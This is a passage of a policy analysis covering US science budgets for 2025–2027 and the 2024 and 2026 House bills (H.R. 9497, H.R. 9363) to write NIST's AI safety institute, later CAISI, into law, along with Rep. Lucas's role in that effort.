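President Trump's request for fiscal year 2026 would have cut the NSF by 57%. Congress instead passed a spending package in January 2026 that cut the NSF by about 3%, with votes of 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, according to Insight Into Academia's *Congress Pushes Back on Trump’s Science Cuts, Offering Stability for University Research*. NIST received a slight increase, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. The House vote suggests that most of Lucas's Republican colleagues did not want the deepest cuts, but his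 own position on the cuts of these two years remains unclear.

Earmarks account for most of the increase in NIST's 2026 budget. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing that July, puts the total at $1,847 million, including $663 million in earmarks, up from $1,157 million in 2025. Without the earmarks, NIST gained only about $27 million, all of it for buildings, while its main research account shrank by about $13 million.

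Trump again asked for deep cuts for 2027. His request would reduce NIST's budget by 54%, or by 28% if earmarks are excluded, according to APS News (2026). House Republicans proposed smaller cuts in the spring (McKenzie 2026, *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump*). The table gives the figures in millions of dollars, with earmarks removed from NIST's 2026 budget.

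| | 2025 | 2026 | Trump's 2027 request | House Republicans' 2027 bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST | 1,157 | 1,184 | 854 | about 1,000 |
| NSF | 9,060 | 8,750 | 3,963 | 7,000 |

AI is one of the few areas at NIST for which Trump requested more money. His request would raise AI funding by $17 million to $73 million, with most of the increase going to CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, whose budget would reach $27 million. It would cut quantum research by $28 million and biotechnology by $19 million, and close a $175 million programme that helps small manufacturers. Biden's 2025 request had increased funding for AI and quantum research together and kept the manufacturing programme. Lucas's warning that AI would push out NIST's other work therefore fits Trump's request much better than Biden's.

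The same thing is happening across federal science. Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, directing the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data into a platform for AI-driven research. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for AI in science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), on the same day that Trump's science adviser told the committee to expect lower research funding overall. At the NSF, even the $655 million requested for AI is below the 2025 level. The agency estimates that it would fund 7% of competitive proposals under Trump's budget, down from 18%.

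Lucas's committee has much less influence over research funding than its laws imply. The CHIPS and Science Act authorised $18.9 billion for the NSF in 2027, nearly five times what Trump requested and more than twice what Congress provided in 2026. Widder (2026), a long-time advocate for the agency, argues in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that such laws gave the agency obligations without the money to meet them, while the appropriations committees kept defending it. This is a fair criticism of ambitious authorisations, including those Lucas's committee helped to write, because an agency still has to attempt its new duties when the money does not come.

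Appropriators do not fully control research spending either. The NSF withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research over the previous year, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to New York Times reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026).

In November 2026 Senate appropriators published a bill that would keep the NSF's funding flat or raise it slightly, according to Gerard's *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents* (2026). The two chambers have not agreed on a final figure for either agency, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Democrats take control of the House in January. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026) names Lofgren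 as the expected leader of the Science Committee.

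## Bills to write NIST's AI institute into law, 2024–2026

The Commerce Department chose the AI Safety Institute's name, mission and place inside NIST, and could change any of them without a vote in Congress. A statute would limit that power. If a law required the commerce secretary to run a centre with certain duties, a secretary who wanted to close it would have to persuade Congress to repeal the law or wait for it to expire. The secretary would still control the staff, and appropriators could still refuse to fund the centre. The National Taxpayers Union, which usually campaigns for lower taxes, argues for legislation in its *AI Action Plan* (2026). It wants Congress to renew the 2020 AI law so that federal AI programmes do not "remain provisional".

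House members have tried twice to put the institute into law, in 2024 with Lucas as a cosponsor and in 2026 without him.

### H.R. 9497, the 2024 bill

Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led the House's bipartisan AI task force. On 9 September 2024 they introduced H.R. 9497, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, with Lucas and Lofgren as cosponsors. The bill would have set up a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability at NIST to evaluate AI systems, study how to measure their reliability, security and safety, and help develop voluntary technical standards. The centre would also have had to support research on risks "across several timescales", which covers both faults in existing systems and possible dangers from more capable ones. A consortium of universities, federal laboratories, companies and civil society groups, much like the one NIST had begun recruiting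 in November 2023, would have identified gaps in the centre's work.

The bill would have given NIST no power to demand companies' data or to enforce anything, and it would have barred federal, state, local and tribal agencies from using information a company shared with the centre to regulate that company. That would have made it safer for a developer to show NIST a failed safety test, but a regulator with authority over the product would have had to find the fault some other way.

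The bill authorised $10 million for fiscal year 2025. The centre would have lasted six years, but the bill set no figure for the other five.

Nine months earlier, Lucas and Lofgren had complained that NIST was choosing researchers without an open competition. H.R. 9497 directed the centre to support research but set no rules for choosing the researchers, so NIST could still have picked them without an open competition. The bill would have required NIST to send the committee an annual report on the centre's budget, goals and metrics, but the report would not have had to list individual awards.

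The bill did more to address scientific quality. The December letter had criticised the lack of agreed definitions in the field, and the bill listed research on common definitions among the centre's possible activities. It would also have bound the centre and the consortium to federal scientific integrity policies and let anyone report violations anonymously. Such policies mainly protect research from officials who want to suppress or distort it. They would not detect honest flaws in test design, such as a contractor's virology quiz that fails to measure what an amateur could do in a laboratory.

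### The September 2024 markups

On 11 September, two days after Obernolte and Lieu introduced H.R. 9497, the House Science Committee approved it and eight other AI bills by voice vote. The others covered topics including AI education, help for small businesses and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Lucas said in a committee statement that the package would keep America competitive "without burdensome or unnecessary regulations". H.R. 9497 did fit that description of regulation, since companies could have ignored the centre entirely.

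Lofgren voted for the bill but had two reservations, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2024), *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. She thought renaming an institute the Biden administration was already setting up would cause needless confusion at home and abroad. She also said the bill "significantly underfunds" the work it would authorise.

Haley Stevens, the Michigan Democrat who had signed the December letter, offered an amendment to lift the $10 million limit. She said Britain had put more than $100 million into its AI safety institute and Canada had pledged $50 million. She withdrew the amendment after talks with Lucas and Lofgren, but said the point had to be made.

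Lucas replied that $10 million was "more than enough to do its work at the present time". Congress had provided the same amount for the institute in 2024, and he said NIST had spent only $5 million that year on all of its AI work. He argued that removing the figure would amount to a blank cheque.

These are weak arguments. The institute spent much of 2024 getting started, so NIST's spending that year is a poor guide to what the institute would need to test advanced models. Appropriators would also still decide how much to provide if the bill authorised funding without naming a figure. Lucas had warned in May that NIST had too much to do with too few resources, yet he was now supporting a bill that gave the institute a long list of duties and no more money. He could have argued that a low ceiling would stop AI from crowding out NIST's other programmes, but he didn't do so at the markup. He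 did offer to keep discussing the amount.

Members also adopted two amendments to H.R. 9497. Sean Casten of Illinois added labour organisations to the groups the centre would work with, and Stevens added privacy and confidentiality to its research subjects.

The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists endorsements from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cohere, along with Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy, two groups that wanted stronger AI safeguards. The companies had reason to support the bill because it would give them one government office to deal with and a promise that their disclosures would not be used against them. The advocacy groups would get a testing body that a new administration could not simply abolish.

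On 25 September the committee approved another AI bill, H.R. 9720, from Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat. She wanted NIST to cover AI in its National Vulnerability Database and to consider how people could voluntarily report AI incidents. A shared record would let companies learn from each other's failures, and voluntary reporting fit the approach Lucas preferred. The bill would also have added work to a database that already had a large backlog.

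Both bills died when the Congress ended in early January 2025. AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* lists no action on H.R. 9497 after the vote on 11 September. Lack of time was probably a large part of the reason. The committee acted less than four months before the end of the Congress, with an election in between, and the Congressional Budget Office did not send the committee its cost estimate, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), until 18 December. The Senate's commerce committee had approved its own bill to authorise the institute in July, with different wording, but that bill also died, without a vote in the full Senate.

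### Four names in three years

The institute survived without a statute. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), it narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, President Trump's cost-cutting office. Less than a week after that report, in early June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

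Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to FedScoop. The charge was odd because the institute had no power to regulate anyone. FedScoop judged that the institute's main role had hardly changed, because it would still test models for dangerous capabilities and security flaws and serve as the industry's contact in the government.

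The emphasis did change, and CAISI's evaluations concentrate on what it calls demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also assesses Chinese and other rival systems for hidden backdoors and works to protect American companies from foreign regulation. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a subcommittee in January 2026 that he wanted NIST to concentrate on "advanced scientific metrology", the science of measurement, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*. Lucas and Lofgren had also wanted better measurement in 2023, but their complaint was about weak methods rather than the political language Kratsios objected to.

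In May 2026 NIST took the word "safety" out of the consortium's name and added innovation and adoption to the group's goals, The National (2026) reported. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reports that Chris Fall became CAISI's director in April and resigned in July, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, to oversee the center.

In September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By late November the centre's website used the name *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, although the page still linked to a "CAISI Assessment" of a Chinese model. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's old AI page under a new title, and it still links to the AI Risk Management Framework by its original name.

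AI developers normally use "superintelligence" only for a system that surpasses human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST's guidance also covers much simpler systems, such as a bank's loan-screening model. Lucas had complained about confusion over terms in 2023, and the order is a clearer case of it because it changes the words NIST itself uses.

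### H.R. 9363, the 2026 bill

Obernolte tried again on 18 June 2026 with H.R. 9363. U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) lists Brian Babin, two other Republicans and Valerie Foushee as his first cosponsors. The table compares the 2024 bill as introduced with the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). Members adopted this rewritten text at the markup a week after the bill's introduction, before they added other amendments.

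| | H.R. 9497 (2024) | H.R. 9363 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Start | Depends on available money | Within 60 days of enactment |
| Main subject | Reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety | Risks to national and economic security |
| Head | NIST's director or a designee | A separate director |
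| Testing | Evaluations and benchmarks, in general terms | Voluntary agreements with developers, including for classified tests |
| Company information | Agencies may not use it to regulate the company | The same, plus secrecy unless the company consents |
| Outside advice | A formal consortium | Consultation at the director's discretion |
| Scientific quality | Integrity policies and anonymous reporting | NIST's internal review of publications, where practicable |
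| Money | $10 million for 2025 | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 |
| Expiry | After six years | After five years |

The 2026 bill would make the centre harder to neglect by requiring the commerce secretary to create it by a deadline and giving its director a place in any White House process on AI policy. However, the secretary could study moving it out of NIST, the agency Lucas had wanted to lead this work. The substitute does not contain the word "safety".

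The centre would have 180 days to define which AI systems it covers, based on their capabilities and security implications. This is closer to Jason Matheny's 2023 advice to the committee than to Lucas's idea of addressing each use of AI separately. The bill would still give the centre no power to regulate, which Babin presented as a strength in the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*.

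The bills have a mixed record on the December 2023 complaints. Neither would require open competition for research money. The 2026 version would put the centre's reports through NIST's internal review, a more direct check on bad research than an integrity policy, unless the director decided that a review was impracticable. It is worse on secrecy, because the director could choose whether to publish an evaluation and could not release information from a company without its consent. Some of this secrecy is sensible for tests involving biological weapons or unpatched security flaws, but it would also leave outsiders unable to reproduce results, which was one of Lucas and Lofgren's complaints.

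The drafting was also untidy. One clause of the substitute still used the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If the bill had become law in 2026, the centre would have expired before the last year for which the bill authorised money.

The committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 to 0 on 25 June. Members added work on standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and on explaining how models reach their outputs. They also told the centre to track AI systems that do AI research themselves, according to the House Science Committee. Foushee withdrew an amendment on assessing risks to children.

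Obernolte withdrew two amendments to his own bill. He thought the bill's $20 million a year was too little for the centre's duties, and one amendment would have raised the authorisation to $100 million. The other would have removed a limit of 15 on the technical experts the centre could hire outside the normal rules, at up to the vice president's salary. Roll Call reports that Babin also favoured more money but wanted to settle the amount later, to avoid endangering the bill. The $20 million was twice the $10 million that Lucas had called more than enough in 2024, but less than the centre's budget in Trump's 2027 request.

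The same day, the committee also voted 29–0 to pass Ross's new bill, H.R. 9333, which revived the idea behind H.R. 9720. It would have NIST run a voluntary reporting programme and a national database for AI flaws, in consultation with the government's cybersecurity agency.

### The fight over state laws

Earlier that month Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a much broader draft that would also put CAISI into law. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, the draft would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, require large developers to publish their safety plans and hire independent auditors, and override state AI laws for three years. The centre would license the auditors, which goes considerably beyond writing voluntary standards.

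The override of state AI laws divided supporters of the institute. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council had both supported H.R. 9497, the 2024 bill. The Council welcomed much of the new draft, but Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the existing floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. Foushee co-chaired a House Democratic commission on AI that rejected the draft as a basis for talks, yet two weeks later she cosponsored the bill that dealt with CAISI alone. Supporters of the centre therefore have good reason to keep it separate from the argument over state laws.

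Obernolte and his allies started to break up the package themselves. In July, a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, took up the package's audits and transparency reports, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

### Lucas after his chairmanship

House Republicans limit their committee leaders to three terms. Lucas had served two as the senior Republican and one as chairman, so Babin took over in January 2025. Lucas stayed on the committee.

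He has been much less involved with the institute since then. He was not an original cosponsor of H.R. 9363, and the legislation tracker PolicyRisk does not list him among the members who had joined it by mid-July 2026. As with the CREATE AI Act, it is unclear whether he voted on the bill in committee. He probably did not oppose it, because nobody voted against it, and Roll Call names Mike Kennedy of Utah and Daniel Webster of Florida as the only members who voted against any of that day's ten bills.

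*Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026) lists "Chairman Lucas" as a cosponsor of Lofgren's Workforce for AI Trust Act, which would pay for AI fellowships and have NIST describe the skills that AI jobs require. Lucas had sponsored the 2024 version with her. But he was no longer chairman, and some of the statement repeats what she had said in 2024, so the reference to him could be left over from the earlier text.

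There is slightly more evidence of Lucas's views on state AI laws. In May 2025 he voted for the House version of Trump's tax and spending bill, which would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision. His vote shows that he was willing to accept the ban as part of a huge bill mainly about other things, but it doesn't show that he would have supported the ban alone. Babin's and Obernolte's statements about CAISI are no better a guide to his views.

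### What happens to the bills in January 2027

Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* records no action on H.R. 9363 after the June vote. Like the CREATE AI Act, the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

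As the expected chair under the new Democratic majority, Lofgren would decide which bills the committee considers. She supported putting the centre into law in both 2024 and 2026. In 2024 she mainly objected to the low funding and the loss of the old name, so she could well bring the idea back with more money. She seems much less likely to support a federal override of state laws. In January 2026 she said Congress should not stop states from protecting their citizens while "we do nothing to pass legislation ourselves". Trump would still have to sign any bill, and his administration has already removed "safety" from the names of both the institute and its consortium.
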